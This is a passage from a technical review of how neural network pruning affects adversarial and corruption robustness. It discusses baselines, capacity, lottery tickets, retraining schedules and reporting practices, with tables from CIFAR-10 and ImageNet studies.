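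### Comparing networks with the same clean accuracy

A simpler solution is to compare networks with equal clean accuracy. If both have clean accuracy $c$, the gap is $c$ minus robust accuracy and the ratio is robust accuracy divided by $c$, so all three measures rank the networks in the same order. At 99% sparsity on ResNet18, PwoA and FlyingBird have nearly equal clean accuracy. PwoA has 76.33% clean and 28.95% robust accuracy, while FlyingBird has 75.40% and 42.02%, so FlyingBird is much more robust on every measure.

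However, pruning itself can lower clean accuracy, so matching may remove part of the effect under study. A dense network matched to the 99% sparse VGG16 would have only 43% clean accuracy, perhaps because its training was stopped early. The comparison would then leave out the 33 points of clean accuracy lost to pruning, and early stopping would be a new confound.

Matching can also bias the choice of networks. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of tumor-detection networks for between one and ten epochs. With more epochs, accuracy tended to rise on data from the training hospitals and fall on data from a new one. They concluded that selecting networks by clean accuracy can miss the ones that perform best on new data. Pruning studies select in a similar way when they pick the sparsest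 network that keeps its clean accuracy, as Wang, Ding and colleagues did in 2018.

Networks with equal scores can still differ in confidence. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared two changes that reduced a network's accuracy by the same amount: corrupting the images, and showing it unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. Corruption lowered the network's confidence by 17.3 points on average and the new subtypes by only 9.9, so a drop in confidence was less likely to reveal the problem with the new subtypes. The study matched the accuracy losses by interpolating between severity levels and dropped any corruption that could not reach the required loss, which left only 3 of the 15 corruptions on one dataset.

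### Reporting both accuracies for both networks

Researchers should report clean and robust accuracy for the pruned network and its dense parent at every sparsity, so that readers can compute the gap and the ratio. They should claim that pruning improved robustness only if robust accuracy rose. If only the gap or the ratio improved, they should state how much clean accuracy fell.

When clean accuracies differ by more than a point or two, researchers should also compare robust accuracy on the images that both networks classify correctly without an attack. Both scores then have the same denominator, so neither network benefits from misclassifying more images before the attack. This set favors easy images, especially if one network is very inaccurate, so researchers should report its size and keep the full test set as the main comparison.

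## The dense network used as the baseline

Most of the comparisons so far have been between a pruned network and its dense parent. Comparing the pruned network with a dense network of its own size instead can lead to the opposite conclusion.

### One experiment, two answers

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, used both baselines. Their method, the ADMM method that Piras and colleagues later retested, prunes a network while training it adversarially. It keeps the working weights $\theta$ and a sparse copy $z$, in which the required share of filters is zero. Each round has three steps:

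1. Adversarial training updates the weights to reduce $\hat{L}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \|\theta_i - z_i + u_i\|^2$, where $\hat{L}$ is the loss on attacked images. The second term pulls the weights of each layer $i$ toward the sparse copy.
2. The method rebuilds the sparse copy from $\theta_i + u_i$, keeping the filters with the largest weights and setting the others to zero.
3. It adds the remaining difference, $\theta_i - z_i$, to $u_i$, so the pull grows wherever the two copies still disagree.

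The unwanted filters shrink toward zero during training, and deleting them at the end does little damage.

Ye and colleagues built each network at several widths, varying the number of filters per layer. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, because a layer's weights connect every input map to every output map. Their width-16 network is a full ResNet-18, and their width-1 network has about 1/256 as many parameters. They pruned every layer by the same share, so a network pruned from width 16 to width 4 has the same shape as a dense network built at width 4 and differs only in the values of its weights.

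The table gives robust accuracy in percent under PGD on CIFAR-10. The dense parent, at width 16, scored 49.31%.

| Width after pruning | Pruned network | Same-size dense network | Pruned minus parent | Pruned minus same-size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.00 | 47.28 | −1.31 | +0.72 |
| 4 | 47.19 | 44.99 | −2.12 | +2.20 |
| 2 | 42.86 | 42.45 | −6.45 | +0.41 |
| 1 | 37.99 | 34.40 | −11.32 | +3.59 |

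At width 4, the pruned network's robust accuracy was about two points lower than its parent's and about two points higher than that of a small network trained from scratch.

Comparing a pruned network with its parent is useful to someone who already has a large robust network and wants to know how much robustness it would lose if shrunk. Someone whose device can only hold a small network can use the comparison with a dense network of the same size. Training a small network directly takes less compute than training a large one and pruning it, and this comparison measures how much robustness the extra compute adds.

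The loss measured against the parent also depends on the parent's size. Ye and colleagues pruned ResNets of widths 2, 4, 8 and 16 down to width 1, and the pruned networks all had robust accuracy between 37.78% and 38.01%. The parents' robust accuracy ranged from 42.45% to 49.31%, so the measured loss was 4.6 points from one parent and 11.3 from another.

Ye and colleagues report 30 pruned networks across two CIFAR-10 architectures and one MNIST architecture. Of these, 29 were more robust than a dense network of the same size, and one tied. Compared with the larger dense networks they were pruned from, 22 were less robust, one tied and seven were more robust. Five of those seven were MNIST networks and none was a ResNet, so whether a pruned network is more robust than the original seems to depend on how much spare capacity the original has for its task.

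### Why robust networks need more capacity

Mądry and colleagues attributed the need for larger networks to the shape of the decision boundary. In adversarial training, the boundary has to separate the whole region an attacker can reach around each point, rather than only the points themselves as in ordinary training.

Suppose, for example, that class A has points at (0, 0) and (4, 4), and class B has one point at (3, 1). The straight line $y = x - 1$ separates them. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 1, each point becomes a square with sides of length 2. The squares don't overlap, so a classifier can still get every attacked point right, but no straight line separates them. The first A square has a corner at (1, −1) and the second has one at (5, 3). The point halfway between these corners is (3, 1), so any straight line with both corners on one side has (3, 1) on that side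 too, even though it belongs to B. Separating the squares takes a boundary with a bend, such as one that assigns to B only the points with $x > 1.5$ and $y < 2.5$, and a network needs extra units to make that bend.

The results of Ye and colleagues fit this account. Reducing the ResNet from width 16 to width 1 lowered clean accuracy by 10.6 points with ordinary training and by 25.6 points with adversarial training. On MNIST, a width-1 network reached 98.25% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it gave the same answer for every image and scored 11.35% with or without an attack, which is the share of test images that show the digit 1.

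But a complicated boundary can't be the whole explanation for that failure. When Ye and colleagues pruned a width-8 MNIST network to width 1, it kept 92.16% robust accuracy. The pruned network has the same shape as the one that failed, so the small architecture can represent a robust boundary, but adversarial training didn't find one from random starting weights. The researchers tried seven ways to set the starting weights, with several optimizers and ten random seeds. Only two combinations trained successfully, and their accuracy was much worse than that of the smallest pruned networks. Ye and colleagues suggested that large networks converge more easily, while small ones get stuck at a saddle point, a flat place in the loss where training stalls.

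"Capacity" can therefore mean how complicated a boundary a network can represent or how easily training finds a good one. The pruned MNIST network beats its same-size baseline by 81 points mostly because the baseline failed to train. The ResNet's 3.6-point lead at width 1 is more informative because the small dense network did learn.

Extra capacity does little for robustness without adversarial training. Ye and colleagues found that ordinarily trained ResNets had 0.00% accuracy under PGD at every width, although a smaller attack budget might have shown a difference. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that widening a network made it more resistant to gradient-based attacks but not to the Carlini-Wagner attack.

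### Size, data and compute

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with size. They adversarially trained eight CIFAR-10 networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. For generated images of a given quality, they fitted the loss as

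$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but $E$ never shrinks. Increasing only the data therefore brings the loss down toward $A/N^{\alpha} + E$ and no further.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports the same flattening for certified robustness. More images and longer training helped less and less when the network stayed the same size.

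Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. As compute increases, the fitted formula gives the lowest loss when network size and data grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the best network is about three times larger and trains on about three times as many images. Bartoldson and colleagues used these rules to train a network that set a record of 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, because some attacks change an image so much that people misclassify it too.

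Their results complicate the choice of a same-size baseline. With the same training compute, their network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network did better because it trained on more images. They also estimated that a network half the size of the best one for a given amount of compute needs only about 10% more compute to match it, if it trains for longer on new images. A small dense network could therefore look worse than a pruned one only because it had too little data or training.

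More data can make up for only a limited amount of shrinking, though. In the fitted formula, it can compensate only until the size term has roughly doubled from its value in the best network for that budget. Pruned networks can also be smaller than any that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and keeps about one million at 90% sparsity, while their smallest network had six million.

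*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reviews this work and notes that image networks become more robust with more depth, width and pretraining data, but that scale alone is not a full solution. It describes the evidence on whether scale helps or hurts the robustness of language models as unresolved.

### Lottery tickets under adversarial training

If small networks fail because of poor starting weights, better ones might help. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network with random weights contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can match the full network when trained alone from its original starting weights. To find one, researchers train the large network, delete its smallest weights and reset the rest to their starting values, often repeating this several times.

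Ye and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST by adversarially training small networks that began with the starting weights of larger ones. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, and the last row shows the same small networks with ordinary random starting weights.

| Starting weights from | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| width 2 | 11.35 | – | – | – |
| width 4 | 11.35 | 11.35 | – | – |
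| width 8 | 11.35 | 90.19 | 94.66 | – |
| width 16 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 91.63 | 95.49 |
| random | 11.35 | 11.35 | 91.38 | 93.51 |

They conclude in their abstract that a small network trained from scratch can't be both accurate and robust, even with inherited starting weights, but the table supports a narrower claim. All six failures are at width 1 or 2, where random starting weights failed too. The other four networks reached at least 90% robust accuracy and 97% clean accuracy, and two of them were more robust than the larger networks their starting weights came from (93.51% at width 8 and 94.65% at width 16).

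Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, reached the opposite conclusion. (Later papers often cite it under Liao's name, which comes first in the 2022 journal version.) They searched for tickets, or sparse subnetworks, in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by removing the smallest weights across the whole network in several rounds. Under PGD with 100 steps, a VGG16 ticket at 90% sparsity scored 45.15% against 44.68% for the dense network, and a ResNet18 ticket at 80% sparsity scored 48.19% against 49.40%. At 95% sparsity, both tickets had lost at least four points.

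Wang, Liao and colleagues attributed the disagreement mostly to the way Ye and colleagues pruned. Removing the same share of weights from every layer can leave small layers with too few, and those layers then limit the whole network. Pavlitska and colleagues describe the difference as filter pruning versus repeated pruning of individual weights.

An experiment in the same paper partly supports both explanations. The researchers pruned trained networks in four ways, then retrained each from either its inherited weights or random ones. The inherited weights helped little or not at all after layer-by-layer filter pruning, but almost always helped after the other three methods, which included layer-by-layer pruning of single weights and channel pruning across the whole network. This suggests that removing whole filters or pruning layer by layer isn't enough to cause the problem alone, but that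 combining them, as Ye and colleagues did, might be. The experiment doesn't test lottery tickets directly, because the inherited weights were trained weights rather than the original starting weights.

Network size may explain at least as much of the disagreement. The width-1 MNIST network has only about 13,000 weights, while a ResNet18 at 90% sparsity still has about a million. In Ye and colleagues' tests, success depended largely on the size of the small network.

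Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, also found robust tickets, but only with carefully chosen learning rates, pruning ratios and network capacity. They pruned once, so repeated pruning isn't essential. Using these tickets cut the total time for adversarial training by up to 49%.

*Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (2022) used another baseline, a sparse network whose remaining connections were chosen at random. On MNIST, its selected network with 1% of the weights was more robust than a random one with 3%. This shows that the choice of connections matters, but it doesn't show whether a sparse network is more robust than a small dense one.

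None of this shows whether filter pruning is the cause. In the survey by Piras and colleagues, all six methods that prune before the main training remove individual weights. A direct test would search for tickets in the same network by pruning filters and by pruning individual weights, then compare the two kinds of ticket at equal parameter counts.

### Dense parents that could be better

A pruned network can beat its dense parent because the parent is less robust than it could be. Wang, Liao and colleagues put the trained weights of a VGG16 ticket back into the full-size network, gave the missing connections their original random values, and trained the whole network for another 45 epochs. Its robust accuracy was 47.53%, compared with 44.68% for the same dense network trained in the usual way. The 90% sparse ticket beat the usual dense network by half a point but trailed the retrained one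 by more than two. On ResNet18 the same procedure gained at most 0.9 points, and some versions scored slightly lower than the usual dense network.

The same caution applies to *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025), whose pruning method raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 68.68% at zero sparsity to 72.76% at 90% sparsity, while competing methods lost robustness. The dense baseline is the method's own version at zero sparsity, so the result doesn't show that the pruned network beats the best dense network of that shape. The pruned network's accuracy is also close to the record that Bartoldson and colleagues set with 500 million training images, which suggests the attack was weaker than AutoAttack or the perturbation budget was smaller than usual.

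### More width with the same number of parameters

Unstructured pruning makes the same-size comparison harder to interpret. A ResNet-18 that loses 90% of its individual weights usually keeps nearly all its filters. A dense network with the same number of parameters has only about a third as many filters per layer, because the parameter count grows with the square of the width. The sparse network's advantage could therefore come from its greater width.

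Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, separated the two effects by widening a dense network and deleting randomly chosen weights before training to keep the parameter count the same. The table gives clean accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

| Width | Dense network | Parameters in dense network | Sparse network with 11.7 million parameters |
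|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 68.03 | 11.7 million | – |
| 90 | 69.11 | 22.8 million | 69.56 |
| 128 | 70.22 | 45.7 million | 70.02 |
| 181 | 70.91 | 90.7 million | 70.66 |
| 256 | 71.89 | 180.6 million | 70.53 |

At width 181, the dense network gained 2.88 points over the original, and the sparse network gained 2.63 with about an eighth as many parameters. Most of the gain therefore came from width. The benefit stopped at width 256, where the sparse network was missing 94% of its weights and also fit its training data less well.

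Golubeva and colleagues measured only clean accuracy. Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to robustness in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*. They made small networks wider or deeper on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while holding the parameter count fixed, and attacked the wider ones with PGD and three other gradient attacks. Robust accuracy first rose with sparsity and then fell at extreme sparsity, together with clean accuracy. They concluded that compressed networks lose robustness because they have fewer parameters, and that sparsity itself does no harm.

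This is good evidence that sparsity need not harm robustness, but it doesn't fully separate robustness from clean accuracy, because the two rose and fell in the same networks. The networks also started out narrow, with a quarter of the usual ResNet18 width, and Golubeva and colleagues found that small networks benefit most from widening. Most importantly, Timpl and colleagues trained on clean images only, so their experiment doesn't show whether a wide, sparse network beats a narrow, dense one under adversarial training, where capacity matters more.

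### Two dense baselines and a random mask

Researchers should compare a pruned network with both its dense parent and a dense network of the same size, and name the baseline whenever they claim that pruning helps or hurts. For the ResNet pruned to width 4, a complete report would give 47.19% for the pruned network, 49.31% for its parent and 44.99% for the same-size dense network.

The parent network, the pruned network and the small dense network need the same training recipe and the same rule for choosing the final epoch, as in comparisons of robust pruning methods. The small dense network should also get as much total compute as was used to train the parent, prune it and retrain the pruned network, with additional training images if they are available. Researchers should train the small dense network from several random starts and report how many runs failed, instead of treating one failed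 run as the baseline.

Studies of unstructured pruning should also include a network as wide as the parent, with randomly chosen weights removed before training and the same sparsity in each layer as the pruned network. If the pruned network beats the small dense network but only matches this random one, its advantage comes from width or from how the sparsity is spread across layers. If it beats both, the choice of which weights to keep or the training they inherited has helped.

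## Retraining after pruning

A pruned network can differ from its dense parent in training time as well as in number of weights. The difference in training time is largest in iterative pruning, which retrains the network after every round of deletions. For example, a network might train for 160 epochs, then go through ten rounds that each remove the smallest fifth of its remaining weights and retrain it for 150 epochs. It would end with $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%, of its weights and 1,660 epochs of training, more than ten times as many as its parent.

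*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020) compares fine-tuning, which usually uses a small learning rate, with weight rewinding and learning rate rewinding. Learning rate rewinding keeps the trained weights and resets only the learning rate, so each round of retraining starts with large steps again.

### Extra training and smaller size, measured separately

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, measured how much each difference contributes to clean accuracy. They pruned networks in rounds with learning rate rewinding and compared them with two kinds of dense network. The first, which they called extended dense training, had the same number of training steps and the same repeated learning rate schedule as the pruned network, but kept all its weights. The second was a series of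 narrower dense networks, each 80% as wide as the one before, trained for the normal number of epochs.

The table gives clean accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. For each procedure, Jin and colleagues picked the network that did best on held-out validation images.

| Network and data | Dense | Dense, extended training | Narrower dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 97.9 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
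| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 69.7 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, 30% wrong labels | 81.6 | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 30% wrong labels | 68.5 | 71.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 |

The difference between the pruned network and its parent splits into two parts:

$$\text{pruned} - \text{dense} = \underbrace{(\text{extended dense} - \text{dense})}_{\text{extra training}} + \underbrace{(\text{pruned} - \text{extended dense})}_{\text{deleting weights}}.$$

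For VGG-16 with correct labels, pruning and retraining raised accuracy by 0.7 points, 0.6 of which came from the extra training. On CIFAR-100, pruning and retraining raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but extra training alone raised it by 1.3, so deleting the weights lowered it by 0.9. These splits are approximate, because the networks that did best on the validation images may have trained for different lengths of time. Still, every pruned VGG-16 that kept more than 1% of its weights was about as accurate as a dense one trained for the same number of epochs.

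Network size mattered much more when some training labels were wrong. Jin and colleagues gave 30% of the training images a random incorrect label and left the test images unchanged. Pruning then raised VGG-16's clean accuracy by 16.0 points, of which extra training accounts for only 3.3. Narrowing the network without extra training raised it by 14.1 points.

The pruned network had largely failed to memorize the wrong labels, which helped it on the test images. Its average training loss on the mislabeled images was 2.99, which corresponds to giving the wrong label a probability of about 5%. The dense VGG-16 had a loss of 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of about 89%. The pruned network also fit the correctly labeled images less well (a loss of 0.53 against 0.07).

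Jin and colleagues ran no attacks, so they didn't measure robust accuracy, but their method also applies to it. If iterative pruning makes a network more robust, the gain could come from the repeated training. Training a dense network for just as long would show whether it does. Jordao and Pedrini fine-tuned their pruned networks for 200 epochs, so their results need the same check.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

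Extra epochs helped Jin and colleagues' dense networks or did no harm. In adversarial training, though, they can lower robust accuracy on test images a lot, because this accuracy can fall late in training, an effect called robust overfitting.

The table gives results from *Sparsity Winning Twice* for a ResNet-18 trained against PGD for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. It compares the dense network with networks that have 10% as many parameters, under PGD with 20 steps. The best epoch is the one with the highest robust accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training images. FlyingBird+ is a version of FlyingBird that also adjusts its sparsity during training. It deletes more weights when the gap between training and validation robustness keeps growing, and restores more when the validation loss stalls.

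| Network | Best epoch | Last epoch | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-18 | 51.10 | 43.61 | 7.49 |
| Small dense network | 46.81 | 45.48 | 1.33 |
| Randomly pruned | 47.09 | 44.97 | 2.12 |
| RobustBird | 49.09 | 46.56 | 2.53 |
| FlyingBird | 50.97 | 48.10 | 2.87 |
| FlyingBird+ | 50.88 | 49.27 | 1.61 |

At 90% sparsity, FlyingBird+ is 5.66 points more robust than the full dense network at the last epoch but 0.22 points less robust at the best epoch. The study tested ten networks of this smaller size, nine sparse and one dense. All ten were more robust than the full dense network at the last epoch, but none was at the best epoch. Stopping the full dense network early therefore removes the smaller networks' whole advantage.

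At 80% sparsity, four of the ten sparse networks still beat the dense one at the best epoch, by at most 0.60 points under PGD. Most of that advantage disappears under AutoAttack, which the study ran on the dense network and three sparse ones. On CIFAR-10, FlyingBird beat the early-stopped dense network by 0.14 points, while FlyingBird+ trailed it by 0.35 and RobustBird trailed it by 1.51. On CIFAR-100, all three trailed. The tables give no spread across runs, so the differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

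The small dense network helps explain the result. Although it had no sparsity, it beat the full-size network by 1.87 points at the last epoch, but it was 4.29 points worse at the best epoch. A small network seems to resist robust overfitting because it can't fit its training images as closely, much as the smaller networks in Jin and colleagues' experiment couldn't memorize wrong labels. At the last epoch, the dense ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 82.4% on the training images and 43.6% on the test images, compared with 64.4% and 49.3% for FlyingBird+.

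Early stopping lowered the dense network's clean accuracy, which was 81.15% at its best epoch and 83.38% at its last. FlyingBird+ at its last epoch had 82.65% clean and 49.27% robust accuracy. That is 1.5 points better on clean images and 1.8 points worse under attack than the early-stopped dense network, so someone who cares mostly about clean accuracy might prefer FlyingBird+.

The sparse networks also needed much less computation. By the study's count, training FlyingBird+ at 90% sparsity took about 9% of the arithmetic operations needed to train the dense network. On hardware that can skip zeros, reaching nearly the same robustness with so little computation would be useful, but that is a separate benefit from an improvement in robustness.

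### Fine-tuning after filter pruning

Both of the dense comparisons above made pruning look less helpful. An experiment by Barsbey and colleagues suggests that retraining can also make pruning look more harmful, or can itself do harm. They adversarially trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and removed the same share of filters from every layer. They then fine-tuned the pruned network either on clean images, until accuracy on clean validation images stopped improving, or adversarially.

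As Barsbey and colleagues removed more filters, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy in both versions, and the two had diverged less before fine-tuning. The paper plots these accuracies without giving the numbers, so the size of the effect is hard to state. They concluded that fine-tuning is itself a source of vulnerability, and linked this to their theory that a network is easier to attack when its weights are concentrated in a few filters.

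Fine-tuning on clean images unsurprisingly reduced robustness, because it optimizes only clean accuracy and does nothing to preserve the robustness that the parent learned. The unpruned parent might also have lost much of its robustness if it had been fine-tuned the same way, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the drop was due to pruning.

The result for adversarial fine-tuning is more informative, since that training does optimize for robustness. But a faster fall doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning made the network less robust. Suppose pruning cuts clean accuracy from 80% to 20% and robust accuracy from 45% to 10%, and fine-tuning then raises them to 75% and 25%. Fine-tuning has raised robust accuracy by 15 points, but the gap to clean accuracy has grown from 10 points to 50, and the robustness ratio has fallen from 0.50 to 0.33. Whether fine-tuning did harm here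 depends on whether one looks at robust accuracy alone or relative to clean accuracy.

Size could also explain the pattern. Ye and colleagues found that shrinking a ResNet reduces accuracy much more under adversarial training than under ordinary training, even when the small network is trained from scratch. A dense network of the same size would show how robust a network this small can be. If it were only as robust as the fine-tuned network, the loss would come from the size. If it were much more robust, the fine-tuning or the inherited weights would be the likelier cause.

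### Learning rates and schedules

Retraining settings can also differ, and they can affect clean accuracy more than the pruning method does. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* shows this for a ResNet34 on 100 classes of ImageNet. The experiment used the same rule to remove 95% of the filters from the first layer of every block at three different points in a 120-epoch run. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, with the starting learning rate for fine-tuning in brackets.

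| Epochs before and after pruning | Smaller learning rate | Larger learning rate | Smaller rate, extra epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 90 | 77.64 (0.01) | 79.57 (0.1) | 79.59 (60 more) |
| 60 and 60 | 70.53 (0.001) | 77.81 (0.01) | 77.33 (180 more) |
| 90 and 30 | 29.89 (0.0001) | 75.20 (0.01) | 78.18 (1,485 more) |

In the last row, accuracy differed by 45 points between learning rates. The extra epochs closed the gap, which shows that the networks with a small learning rate had not finished training. The paper attributes this to pruning making networks harder to train, so they need either larger steps or much more time to recover.

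The filter-pruning papers that the study lists fine-tuned on ImageNet for 20 epochs to 180 or more, with starting learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01. Most comparisons between methods require only that the methods start from the same dense network. One of the oldest methods removes the filters with the smallest weights. When the study fine-tuned a ResNet50 pruned this way for 90 epochs with a better learning rate, the network reached 75.24% accuracy on ImageNet. That matched or beat several methods published up to four years later at a similar speedup.

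The settings can even decide whether pruning beats training a small network from scratch. Liu and colleagues concluded that, for filter pruning with the layer sizes fixed in advance, training from scratch does as well or better. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* points out that they had fine-tuned one of the main methods with a learning rate of 0.001 for 20 epochs. In its own test at 95% pruning, the small network trained from scratch reached 76.67%, and the result for the pruned one depended on what the comparison held equal:

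- With the same learning rate schedule over the whole run, pruning reached 77.64% at best.
- With the same number of epochs but a larger learning rate after pruning, it reached 79.57%.
- With the same total computation, it reached 75.79%, because the large network could train for only about 2.5 epochs before pruning.

Pruning does better in the first two comparisons and worse in the third. The second may also be unfair, because a better training schedule might have improved the small network trained from scratch too.

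In *Network Pruning That Matters*, Le and Hua (2021) argue that learning rate rewinding recovers more accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning because it uses a large learning rate. They found that randomly pruned networks retrained with a good schedule often beat networks pruned by a careful method and fine-tuned conventionally. In a post about the work, Le added that random pruning fell behind again when both networks were retrained identically. The careful method was therefore better, but an ordinary difference in retraining was enough to hide its advantage.

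All these experiments measured clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is probably at least as sensitive to the fine-tuning schedule, since adversarial training can stop too soon or overfit. HARP's robust accuracy at 99% sparsity was about 3 points lower in the S2AP paper than in the earlier benchmark, which could be due to a difference in the fine-tuning schedule or to chance.

### No retraining, clean retraining and adversarial retraining

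Testing a network straight after pruning is the only way to see the effect of the deletions alone. This works well if the pruned network still functions, as HARP's ResNet18 did at 90% sparsity. But when Sazdar and colleagues removed the smallest weights without retraining, clean accuracy on unfamiliar image styles fell by almost half. Low robust accuracy in such a network is mostly due to its poor accuracy in general.

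Retraining a pruned network on clean data recovers clean accuracy, but its effect on robustness depends on how the original network was trained. An ordinarily trained network has little robustness to lose, so the main risk to the comparison is that the pruned network benefits from longer training. An adversarially trained network has much more robustness, and clean retraining can erase it. Even if two studies removed the same weights, one that started with an ordinarily trained network could find a small gain in robustness, while one that started with an adversarially trained network could find a large loss.

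Adversarial retraining can preserve robustness, but it biases the comparison if the parent network was trained only on clean images. Most of the pruned network's advantage would then come from adversarial training rather than pruning.

Differences in retraining could explain some of the published conflicts. In Pavlitska and colleagues' review, both studies that found pruning helpful had retrained their networks, so the gains may have come from longer training. Similarly, Wang, Liao and colleagues' pruned VGG16 subnetwork (a "lottery ticket") outperformed its dense parent, but not a dense network given another 45 epochs of adversarial training.

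Differences in retraining don't explain all of the disagreement, however. Guo et al. (2018) and Wang, Ding et al. (2018) both retrained on clean images but reached opposite conclusions. Barsbey et al. and HARP both used adversarial fine-tuning and also got different results, but HARP removed individual weights and chose how many to remove from each layer, while Barsbey et al. removed filters evenly across layers. Studies of corrupted images also differ in how they retrain, with some fine-tuning the network and others rewinding its weights as in lottery-ticket pruning.

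### A dense network with the same extra training

Researchers who retrain a pruned network should continue training its dense parent in the same way, with no weights deleted. Both networks need the same number of extra epochs, the same learning-rate restarts, and the same mix of clean and adversarial images. For iterative pruning, one extended run of the dense network is enough for every sparsity if the researchers save a copy at the end of each round, because each copy has trained for as long as the pruned network from that round.

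Using the same schedule for the pruned and unpruned networks is fair only if it suits both. Researchers should therefore try the same few starting learning rates on each network and choose the best for each using validation images. When the training is adversarial, they should also choose each network's epoch by its accuracy on held-out attacked images, and report the last epoch's results as well.

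Giving small dense networks as much training as iteratively pruned ones takes more compute, because each width needs its own full run, while iterative pruning reuses the training from earlier rounds. Jin and colleagues judged the extra compute excessive, so they pruned to the final sparsity in one step and gave narrower dense networks the same number of training steps. A robustness study with this design would train a pruned network, its parent and a small dense network equally, then compare them under attack. Researchers should also record the pruned network's clean and robust accuracy before retraining, to show whether retraining lowered robust accuracy or only raised it more slowly than clean accuracy.

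## Image corruptions: three studies with different answers

Three studies tested whether pruned networks lose more accuracy than their dense parents on corrupted images, such as grainy or foggy photographs, with no attacker involved. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that pruning made networks much more sensitive to corruption. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) found that a network tolerates less pruning on corrupted images than on clean ones. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) found pruned networks that were more accurate than their parents on corrupted images.

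### Gradual pruning on ImageNet

Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and removed the smallest weights gradually during training, up to 90% of them. Pruned and dense networks trained for the same 32,000 steps, about 90 epochs, so extra training can't explain a difference between them. They then tested the networks on ImageNet-C. For each corruption $c$, they divided the change in accuracy by the dense network's accuracy on the same corruption:

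$$\text{relative change}_c = \frac{a_c^{\text{pruned}} - a_c^{\text{dense}}}{a_c^{\text{dense}}}.$$

The table gives accuracy in percent for clean images and six of the twelve corruptions they list. The averages in the last row cover all twelve.

| Images | Dense | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity | Relative change at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 76.68 | 75.02 | 72.60 | −5.3% |
| brightness | 69.49 | 67.50 | 64.12 | −7.7% |
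| fog | 56.21 | 54.46 | 50.36 | −10.4% |
| frosted glass blur | 40.89 | 38.75 | 36.87 | −9.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43 | 42.01 | 32.88 | −27.6% |
| shot noise | 43.82 | 39.88 | 30.80 | −29.7% |
| impulse noise | 42.23 | 37.91 | 25.29 | −40.1% |
| average of twelve corruptions | 50.62 | 48.12 | 43.29 | −14.5% |

(The paper's main text attributes the 40% drop to shot noise, but the accuracies show that it belongs to impulse noise.)

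Dividing by the dense network's accuracy makes the same loss look larger on harder corruptions. On frosted glass blur, the 90% sparse network lost 4.0 points, about the same as the 4.1 points it lost on clean images. The relative changes are −9.8% and −5.3%, because the dense network was already much worse on the blurred images. The sparse network lost between 4.0 and 6.0 points on each of the nine corruptions other than noise, not much more than on clean images. It lost 12.6 to 16.9 points on the three kinds of noise. Most of the extra sensitivity that Hooker and colleagues found at 90% sparsity is therefore to noise.

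They also tested the networks on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that its creators chose because networks tend to get them wrong. Accuracy fell steadily with sparsity, from 0.89% for the dense network to 0.62% at 50% sparsity and 0.36% at 90%. The relative drop of 60% is another floor effect, because the number of correct answers fell only from about 67 to 27. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses, is more informative here. It fell from 7.56% to 4.47%, or from about 567 images to 335.

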